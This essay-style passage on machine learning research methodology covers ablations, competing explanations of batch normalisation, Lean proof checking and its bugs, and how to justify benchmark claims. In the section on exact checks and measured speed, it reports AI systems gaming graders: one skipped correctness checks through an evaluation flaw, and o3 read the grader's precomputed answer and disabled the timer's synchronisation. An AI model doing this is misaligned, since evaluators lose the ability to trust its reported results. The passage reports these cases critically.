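Testing every combination of a method's parts soon becomes impractical. Ten parts that can each be present or absent allow 1,024 combinations, whereas removing one part at a time requires testing only 11 systems, including the full one. Krishnamachari suggests testing a carefully chosen subset of the combinations if there are too many to test.

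Each system also needs several training runs, because scores vary with the random seed. Krishnamachari's rule of thumb is that detecting a difference $\Delta$ takes about $8/(\Delta/s)^2$ pairs of runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs. For a half-point difference and an $s$ of one point, that is 32 pairs. An interaction combines four scores instead of two. If the runs are independent and equally noisy, this doubles the variance, so each system needs about twice as many runs.

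Even a clean ablation measures a part's contribution on only one benchmark, as Krishnamachari points out, and the part may not help on another. Lipton and Steinhardt want more ablations but accept that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. As an exception, they cite the paper behind the 2012 ImageNet victory, which combined several techniques without ablations. Some of the techniques later turned out to be unnecessary, but the result was so important and the experiments so expensive that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile.

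### Testing a reason

An ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hooker illustrates the difference with programs for the satisfiability problem. The input is a list of formulas such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not-$x_1$ or $x_2$". The task is to find out whether setting each variable to true or false can make every formula true. Many programs set one variable, simplify the formulas, and repeat, going back whenever a formula becomes false. A branching rule picks the variable to set next and the value to try first.

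Researchers suspected that the branching rule was a key to these programs' speed, but the programs in public competitions also differed in many other ways. Hooker's remedy was to compare programs that were identical except for the rule. That would show which rules were better, and he and a colleague, V. Vinay, then tested two possible reasons:

- Good rules lead to smaller problems that are likely to be satisfiable.
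- Good rules simplify the problem as much as possible.

They turned each reason into a mathematical model that predicted which rules would do best. Experiments clearly contradicted the predictions based on satisfiability and agreed with those based on simplification. The agreement is weaker evidence than the contradiction, because a third reason might lead to the same predictions. Hooker called the study only a first step.

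The study's programs would have done badly on a leaderboard. They were slower than some published ones because Hooker and Vinay had deliberately left out devices that would have obscured the effect of the rules. Hooker also advised against timing such programs at all. He thought the experimenter should count the steps in the search, because that was what the models predicted. He still saw a use for benchmarks in development, when someone has to choose a finished product, but for research he wanted controlled experiments. He thought it would be absurd to base structural engineering solely on contests between complete bridges.

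### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, or BatchNorm, is a part that almost everyone agrees is useful, though researchers have disagreed for years about why. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, and it quickly became a default part of image networks. During training, it takes the outputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$ of one unit for a batch of $m$ examples, computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and passes on

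$$z_i = \gamma\,\frac{y_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 become roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If an update to an earlier layer changes the outputs to 14, 18, 22 and 26, BatchNorm still passes on the same four numbers.

Every training step changes the early layers and therefore the inputs to the later ones, which have to keep adapting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and argued that BatchNorm speeds up training by reducing it.

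Lipton and Steinhardt use the claim that BatchNorm works by reducing internal covariate shift as an example of speculation that readers mistook for an explanation. The 2015 paper never specified how to measure the shift, so nobody could check whether BatchNorm reduced it. Later authors still described internal covariate shift as a well-known reason that deep networks are hard to train.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation that BatchNorm works by keeping layers' inputs stable. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, and it reached 83% test accuracy with BatchNorm and 80% without. Then they trained a third version with random noise added after every BatchNorm layer. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every training step, which made the layers' inputs even less stable than in the network without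 BatchNorm. If the explanation were right, the benefit of BatchNorm should have disappeared. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary BatchNorm, and much better than the one without.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of the shift, measuring how much a layer's gradient changed after the earlier layers had taken their step. By this measure, BatchNorm often increased the shift. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer linear network. Without BatchNorm there was almost no shift, and with it the gradients before and after the step were nearly uncorrelated, yet the network with BatchNorm trained far better.

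These results are strong evidence against the claim that BatchNorm helps by giving each layer stable inputs, though a weaker version of the claim might still be true. The same amount of noise stopped the network without BatchNorm from training at all, perhaps because its effects built up from layer to layer. In the noisy BatchNorm network, each normalisation removes much of the shift caused by the previous layer's noise.

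### The smoothness account

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that BatchNorm makes the loss smoother. If the gradient changes sharply during a training step, a long step can easily increase the loss, so a steadier gradient allows longer steps and faster training. In their measurements, the gradient varied up to nearly a hundred times less with BatchNorm, especially early in training.

They also proved a theorem about adding one BatchNorm layer to a network while keeping the weights the same. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's $m$ outputs in the original network, $\hat g$ the same gradient after adding BatchNorm, and $\hat y$ the normalised outputs. Then

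$$\|\hat g\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf 1, g\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle g,\hat y\rangle^2\right).$$

The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would move all the outputs up or down together, and the second is the part that would spread them out or squeeze them together. BatchNorm cancels both kinds of change, so neither can affect the loss. If $\gamma$ is no larger than $\sigma$, the new gradient can't be longer than the old one.

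In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) objected that the smoothness theory of BatchNorm treats one layer at a time and ignores how layers affect each other. They measured the curvature of the loss for whole networks, with and without BatchNorm. Removing BatchNorm made the loss sharper in networks with 32 or 38 layers, as the theory predicts, but flatter in a 20-layer network.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) raises a deeper problem. Consider a single parameter $w$ with the loss $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to

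$$w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w,$$

which moves towards the minimum only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. When the researchers trained real networks, the largest curvature typically rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there, with or without BatchNorm. Santurkar and colleagues' own graph fits this pattern. They had used a learning rate of 0.1, and their smoothness measure hovered around 20, which is $2/0.1$, for both networks.

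In another of their comparisons, BatchNorm appeared to make a large difference, but they had measured the gradient's change over a distance 30 times as long as the actual training step. Over the actual step, the difference vanished. The 2021 paper therefore finds no evidence that BatchNorm makes the loss smoother along the training path, although the smoothness over longer distances might explain why it allows larger learning rates. In its image test, the network with BatchNorm still trained faster at every learning rate, so something other than smoothness along the path must have helped. That test used only 5,000 images and computed each gradient from all of them at once, whereas developers normally use small batches.

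Other explanations have appeared since 2018. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that BatchNorm helps by separating the length of a unit's weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each separately. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, writes that the mechanism "remains largely unexplained" and proves that, when the inputs to the normalisation layers vary widely, each of these layers lowers the limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. These reductions multiply across layers. Than's proofs cover simple feedforward networks and include layer normalisation, a relative of BatchNorm that uses the mean and spread of a single example and is common in language models.

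Textbooks have been slow to reflect this. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teach the moving-target explanation. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the smoothness account because it is easier to test, and calls the two complementary. That seems too generous to the moving-target explanation, which failed the most direct test anyone has given it. The smoothness account has done better, but it doesn't hold for every network or at the scale of a single training step.

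### The "alchemy" dispute

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht also used BatchNorm as an example in a December 2017 talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They compared the field to alchemy because its methods produced practical results that nobody could properly explain. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wrote that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", correcting the many listeners who had taken the talk as a demand for more theorems. They objected that empirical work had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked. They wanted controlled experiments like those of physicists, along with simple theorems, and they didn't want the field to invent any less.

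They also corrected two mistakes of their own. Rahimi had forgotten to say on stage that BatchNorm works amazingly well in practice. And a colleague found that one of their examples of fragile training had an ordinary cause. A change in how a program rounded numbers had turned Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is valuable, but argued that working inventions have almost always come before the theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought this was natural, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because researchers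 had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, for lack of a guarantee that training would converge. LeCun wrote that if Rahimi was unhappy with the current understanding, he should work on improving it.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that theory wasn't the problem, and that "math for math's sake" wouldn't help. He deeply respected people who can build working systems by intuition. But newcomers can't learn that intuition from papers about entire models, so he wanted experts to pass it on through simple experiments and theorems.

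The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. LeCun's history is a good argument against making people wait for a theory before they use a method, but Rahimi and Recht had not asked for that. The history also doesn't show that an explanation will appear on its own once a method is popular. BatchNorm had more than 6,000 citations when Santurkar and colleagues tested the standard explanation of why it works. Their experiment used a small image network and needed no new theory, and they could have run it three years earlier. They cited Rahimi and Recht's talk and thanked both speakers for comments on a draft.

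### Judging research by its ideas

*Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) lists Hooker among many critics whose warnings the field has largely neglected. One reason it gives is that reviewers at machine learning conferences tend to ask for either a proof of a theorem or an improvement to an application, and an experiment that only increases understanding provides neither.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes changing what reviewers look for. A paper should start from an idea, meaning a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, with limits on where it applies. The authors should then derive a signature, a measurable pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and design an experiment to detect it. It should include a control case where the idea predicts no such pattern. Diaz-Rodriguez would still use benchmarks and theorems, but as tools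 for testing ideas.

One of his examples is mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two pictures. A blend of 70% cow and 30% camel gets a label blended in the same proportions. This is supposed to make the model behave almost linearly between training examples. If it does, the model's internal score for "camel" should rise in a roughly straight line as a picture changes gradually from a cow to a camel. This prediction is much more specific than a prediction of higher accuracy, and a small laboratory can check it.

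Diaz-Rodriguez also describes a hypothetical study of how language models stay on topic. A simplified theory of attention, the mechanism that lets these models relate words to one another, suggests that a longer prompt should keep a model closer to the prompt's topic. If so, the model's continuation should become more similar to the prompt as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 tokens. The control is a simple recurrent network, an older design without attention, which should not show this increase.

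A good signature is hard to choose, as this example shows. A longer prompt also contains more information about its topic, so any model that makes good use of its input might show the same rise. The comparison with the recurrent network again can't isolate the effect of attention, because that network presumably also differs from a language model with billions of parameters in size and training. A better control would be a network of similar size, trained on the same text, that differs only in how it relates words. The noise experiment on BatchNorm was more decisive because, under the standard explanation, the benefit should have disappeared, and it didn't.

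Diaz-Rodriguez considers the objection that researchers can tune a small, specialised experiment until it confirms the explanation they prefer, and that a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate. He replies that explicit signatures and control cases can make such experiments at least as rigorous as a benchmark. This seems right only if researchers commit to the signature before they see the data. Herrmann and colleagues argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory, although researchers present them as tests of a hypothesis. A pattern noticed during exploration is a good source of ideas, but testing the idea takes a new experiment in which the pattern could fail to appear.

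## What if the referee is a proof checker?

A leaderboard's referee could accept a submission only if it contains a valid proof, instead of counting errors on test data. It would not check how a competitor found the proof, just as the MNIST referee did not check how LeNet-5 reads digits, but an accepted proof would hold for every case that meets the theorem's assumptions. This is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that a scoring referee cannot provide mathematical rigour. It became a practical matter in 2026 because AI systems began producing hundreds of proofs.

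### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean is mathematicians' favourite.

Lean borrows an idea from programming, where every piece of data has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and a function accepts only data of the right type. In Lean, every mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof that every multiple of 4 is even is a function with two inputs, a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4. Given 12 and a proof that 12 = 4 × 3, it returns a proof that 12 is even. Nobody can use it to show that 7 is even, because that would require a proof that 7 is a multiple of 4.

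A long proof combines a huge number of such functions. Lean's kernel, a small program, only checks that each one receives inputs of the right type. People rarely write these expressions by hand. They use tactics, programs that construct them. The Lean Language Reference points out that a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The same applies to an AI model that writes the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that users can export the finished expressions and check them with another program.

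Formal proofs used to require enormous human work. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs whose author may be trying to mislead the reader, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. One check lists the axioms a proof depends on, which reveals any step skipped with the placeholder `sorry`. The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

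### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel dropped part of an unusual kind of definition before checking it, so a badly formed expression there could go unchecked. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug could get past comparator as well. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's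 report.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, a checker written independently in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel missed, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Two such programs would rarely fail on the same proof by chance, but someone trying to get a false proof accepted can find a bug in each and build a proof that uses both.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the effort, and writes that he knows of no case of one catching an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, so they aren't quite counterexamples to Paulson's claim, but they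 show that a second checker would have stopped anyone who tried to exploit them.

Since October Lean has come with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a proof that one of them, con-leche, is consistent. Every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't contain a contradiction unless set theory does. We still have to trust Lean's official kernel, which checked this proof, and the compiler that builds con-leche, which could have bugs. Con-leche can recheck Mathlib, Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

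### Does the formal statement match the claim?

No kernel can detect that someone has proved the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n \ge 3,\quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement and someone would look for the reason.

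The more dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. If the condition $p + q = n$ becomes $p + q - n = 0$, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even $n$ from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks in an online version of comparator accepted a proof based on this kind of substitution. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

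A Lean expert would spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Xena thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is good evidence against mistakes like the one in the Fermat example, but not against ones like that in the Goldbach example. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large formalisation effort but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

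OpenAI's recent release shows how much can depend on whether the formal statement matches the claim. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three didn't.

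The code does not always cover a manuscript's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had claimed only that the code went with the paper. Its December papers on four-dimensional spheres have a similar gap. Lean accepted a proof that one space has the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, which goes beyond the theorem Lean checked.

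Even when the statement matches, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can replace a faulty step with a sound one, because it only has to produce code that Lean accepts. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still holds if its formal statement is right. But a student learning the written proof can't rely on Lean's check, because Lean checked a different proof.

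### Exact checks and measured speed

A referee can be exact without being a general proof checker. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous record for such matrices was 49, which comes from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

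A scheme like this first computes 48 products, each a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries of the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of those products. If the weights are $u$, $v$ and $w$, the scheme is correct exactly when

$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk} = T_{ijk}$$

for all $i$, $j$ and $k$ from 1 to 16. Here $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if entry $k$ of the true answer contains the product of entry $i$ of the first matrix and entry $j$ of the second, and 0 otherwise. That makes $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equations, which a computer can check in exact arithmetic. Passing them proves that the scheme works for every pair of matrices, not only for some that a referee tried.

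The check shows that 48 multiplications are enough, but not how much better another scheme could be. Applied recursively, this scheme multiplies $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{2.79}$ steps. OpenAI has since proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, greeted this result as the answer to a central mystery of algorithms.

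Search works less well when the referee measures speed. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that wrote programs for graphics processors and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users reran one of the most impressive programs and found it was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. A few months later the evaluation organisation METR described how OpenAI's o3 model, asked to speed up a program, searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already worked out. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish.

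The Collatz episode shows that an exact checker can be exploited too, but the damage is easier to repair. A proof is a fixed text, so anyone can check it again years later with corrected software, without running any of its author's code. To measure speed, the referee has to run the submitted program, which can interfere with the measurement. Even without interference, a timing covers only one machine and the inputs that the referee tried.

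### The proof about 3SUM and shortest paths

Some questions about how fast a problem can be solved need a proof, because timing programs can't settle them. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, and the standard algorithm takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and its standard algorithm takes about $n^3$. Theorists had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that gives the main reason for this assumption, which is that many people had looked for a better algorithm and failed.

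Both assumptions are false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, give algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. No timing could have revealed this. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm saves a factor of $n^{0.0008}$, which reaches 2 only when

$$n = 2^{1/0.0008} = 2^{1250} \approx 10^{376}.$$

An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who rewrote it. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model formalised the main results in Lean, including the running times and every earlier result they depend on. This confirmed that the algorithms are correct and as fast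 as the paper states, but it did not cover several further results, such as the versions for real numbers.

The original proof reinvented known results, used more algebra than it needed, and was hard for non-experts to follow. The rewritten version explains the main idea in a paragraph. Suppose we multiply an $N \times D$ matrix by a $D \times N$ matrix, where $D$ is much smaller than $N$, but need only $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ of the $N^2$ entries in the product. Computing those entries one at a time takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ steps, and fast matrix multiplication takes slightly more than $N^2$ because it computes every entry. The new algorithm starts from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that affect only unwanted entries. This takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps, fewer than there are entries in the full product. Theorists had already translated 3SUM and shortest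 paths into problems of this kind to show that the matrix problems were hard. The same translations now turn a fast matrix algorithm into fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams also explain why operations can be skipped. Coppersmith's method uses an algebraic identity due to Arnold Schönhage, which is so sparse that many operations contribute only to unwanted entries. The two had earlier tried the same approach with other identities, including the better-known Coppersmith–Winograd ones, without success, so the comparison works rather like an ablation.

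The paper also shows where there is room for improvement. For instance, one of the translations loses half of the saving in the exponent. In the same month, *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) presented translations without such losses and extended the method to larger values of $D$. Formalising a draft of that paper exposed three errors, including a factor of 2, although the formalisation leaves out the running times. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) also appeared that month.

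A small experiment suggests how useful an idea can be before anyone has a proof. Vassilevska Williams gave two publicly available Claude models Coppersmith's paper and her student Shyan Akmal's 2023 notes on the failed attempts. The notes contained no successful proof that a checker could have accepted, but each model found the essential algorithm after two prompts. Without the notes, neither could complete even the first step in three tries. With so few runs, this result is only suggestive.

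### Proofs that explain

The proof of the four-colour theorem is the classic case of one that convinces people without satisfying them. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and used a computer to check that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no person could read and check the whole proof, and that accepting it therefore meant trusting an experiment. Georges Gonthier largely answered this worry in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq, another proof checker. But many mathematicians still felt they didn't know why four colours are enough.

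A proof checker can also reject a proof that contains a useful idea. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem was wrong, though nobody found the mistake for 11 years. A checker would have rejected it immediately. Yet its central idea, swapping two colours along a chain of countries, was sound enough to prove that five colours suffice, and Appel and Haken built on it.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that changing the property changes the result in a way one can follow. One of his examples is the formula

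$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

A proof by induction that $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ checks the formula for $n = 1$ and then shows that it stays true whenever $n$ increases by one. Another proof writes the sum forwards and, underneath, backwards. Each of the $n$ columns adds up to $n+1$, so the two rows together make $n(n+1)$, which is twice the sum. Lean would accept either proof, but the second also shows that the result depends on the equal spacing of the numbers. In 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, for instance, each column adds up to 18, so the sum is 4 × 18 / 2 = 36.

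Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that no proof is explanatory in itself, because whether it explains anything depends on what the reader wants to know. If they are right, a checker is even less able to identify explanations, since its verdict doesn't depend on the reader. Some publishers of AI proofs now treat validity and understanding separately. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes another standard assumption of complexity theory and has a Lean formalisation. The website that hosts it labels it "Human understanding: some parts". At Axiom, mathematicians write an explanation for each formal proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

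### Examining the authors

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because authors can now solve important open problems without understanding them. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee worries that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own papers. The committee also predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. The public list of submissions has 1,665.

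Nobody may now author more than five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the call for papers requires authors to disclose any substantial use. Every submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the problem and the ideas behind the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

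The video is a sensible experiment but a weak test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote and nobody asks follow-up questions in a recording. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos, which total between 550 and 830 hours.

### What survives of the case against scores

A proof checker can establish a theorem regardless of how someone found the proof, as long as a person has confirmed what the formal statement means. An ordinary benchmark score is not a proof because it rests on a sample of cases. The claim that a verdict doesn't explain the result also holds for proof checkers, since they accept illuminating and opaque proofs alike.

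Most machine learning leaderboards couldn't use a proof as their test of correctness. Lean can check that a matrix scheme is correct because a formula defines the right answer. But no formula defines which pictures show a 7, since that depends on what the people who wrote the digits meant. A certificate can guarantee that small changes to a picture won't alter a network's answer, but only human labels can show whether that answer is right.

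## How do evaluators combine scores, analysis and the study of failures?

No formula defines which pictures show a cow, so anyone using an image classifier has to decide how far to trust its test score. Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, distinguish two ways of justifying a prediction method. Outcome reasoning compares the method's predictions with what happened and ignores how the method works, as a leaderboard does. Model reasoning examines how the method turns inputs into predictions. For example, taller people tend to weigh more, so a linear regression that predicts weight should have a positive coefficient for height, which can be checked before the model makes any predictions.

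Outcome reasoning is much faster, because it can compare any two methods by their predictions, however differently they work. But it can only assess predictions that a method has already made. Rodu and Baiocchi therefore argue that winning a contest does not by itself justify using a method. Its users also need to be able to keep checking and correcting it, much as competitors do during a contest.

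### When is a score enough?

Rodu and Baiocchi turn this into four tests of the problem, which people can apply without understanding the algorithm:

- **Measurement:** can users compare the predictions with real outcomes once the method is in use?
- **Adaptability:** can they correct the method before circumstances change again?
- **Resilience:** can they afford the errors that build up in the meantime?
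- **Agnosis:** can the people affected accept not knowing how the method works, even if it may conflict with their beliefs?

Outcome reasoning is enough if the answer to all four questions is yes. Otherwise, Rodu and Baiocchi want model reasoning before anyone uses the method.

Film recommendation usually passes. The service sees whether subscribers watch a recommended film and how they rate it, and it can retrain its system on the new ratings. A bad recommendation wastes an evening at most, and few subscribers mind not knowing why the service recommended a film. The service rarely learns about good films it failed to recommend, but this matters little when there are plenty of others.

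When a court uses a method's predictions to decide whom to jail, it cannot fully measure the method's error rate. Suppose it uses the method to predict which of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, jails the 300 with the highest predicted risk, and releases the other 700, of whom 140 reoffend. Those 140 are errors. Nobody can observe what the 300 would have done if released, so anywhere from none to all of them could be errors too. The overall error rate is therefore somewhere between 14% and 44%, and using the method on ten times as many defendants would not narrow that range.

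The other three tests also raise problems. A recession could change how often people reoffend before the court has collected enough outcomes to correct the method. A wrong prediction can take away someone's freedom. And a defendant facing prison can reasonably demand a better reason than a computer's high risk score, especially since courts often consider why a person acted.

Rodu and Baiocchi imagine a court that holds a contest for such a method. Company A wins with an extremely complicated algorithm. Company B does noticeably worse and keeps its algorithm secret. Company C comes third but is willing to publish its method, which is based on linear regression. The court chooses A. Rodu and Baiocchi think A should probably be disqualified, because nobody can check how its algorithm reaches its predictions. B's staff may understand their own algorithm, but everyone else has to trust them.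 Only C has offered an argument that defendants and their lawyers can examine.

This is persuasive about what a court owes a defendant, but even if C's method were published, the court would not know how many of the 300 people in prison would have reoffended. The coefficients could show that the method penalises something irrelevant or unjust, but not how accurate it is. If C is less accurate than A, choosing it could mean jailing more people by mistake. Rodu and Baiocchi themselves doubt that a court should use a prediction tool here at all.

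The answers also depend on who is asked. A trading firm with large reserves may be content with any algorithm that makes money, while a family may want to know whether the same algorithm fits its ethical principles. A hospital administrator sees thousands of predictions from software that decides which callers need a doctor, and can use the mistakes to improve it, but a patient depends on a single prediction.

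In practice the tests are a matter of degree. Researchers at the Pew Research Center wanted to identify which of 44,792 Facebook posts by members of the US Congress were about sexual assault. They labelled about 500 by hand, trained a classifier on them, and spot-checked its labels on the rest. This failed the measurement test, because the purpose was to avoid reading every post. Rodu and Baiocchi still find the approach acceptable because a few wrong labels would do little harm. If the results had decided where millions of dollars went, they would have wanted people to check many more posts.

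### Matching the evidence to the claim

Researchers usually want to claim more than that a method is safe to try. Freiesleben and Zezulka propose four steps for getting from a score to a larger claim:

1. State exactly what you want to infer from the score.
2. List the conditions under which that inference would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, and repeat if necessary.

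They compare the conditions to the spans of a bridge, which can fail because of one bad span however sound the others are. An evaluator should therefore concentrate on the weakest condition. The third step is where fair comparisons, ablations, mathematical analysis and the study of failures come in, and the right choice depends on the claim. Take the earlier example of an image classifier whose score rose from 80.0% to 84.5% after its authors had added a component and tuned it more carefully:

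| Claim | Condition that needs support | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The new model makes fewer errors on similar pictures | The test pictures are unseen, representative and numerous enough | A paired test on fresh pictures |
| The new method is better than the old one | Both had equal tuning, and the lead is not down to one lucky training run | A fair comparison with repeated runs |
| The new component causes the gain | Nothing else that changed could explain it | An ablation |
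| No small change to a picture alters the answer | The assumptions of a theorem hold | A proof, such as a smoothing certificate |
| The model recognises the animal and not the background | No shortcut explains the score | A study of its failures |

More evidence strengthens a claim only if it is the right kind of evidence for that claim. A million extra test pictures would make the first claim very secure but add no support for the third.

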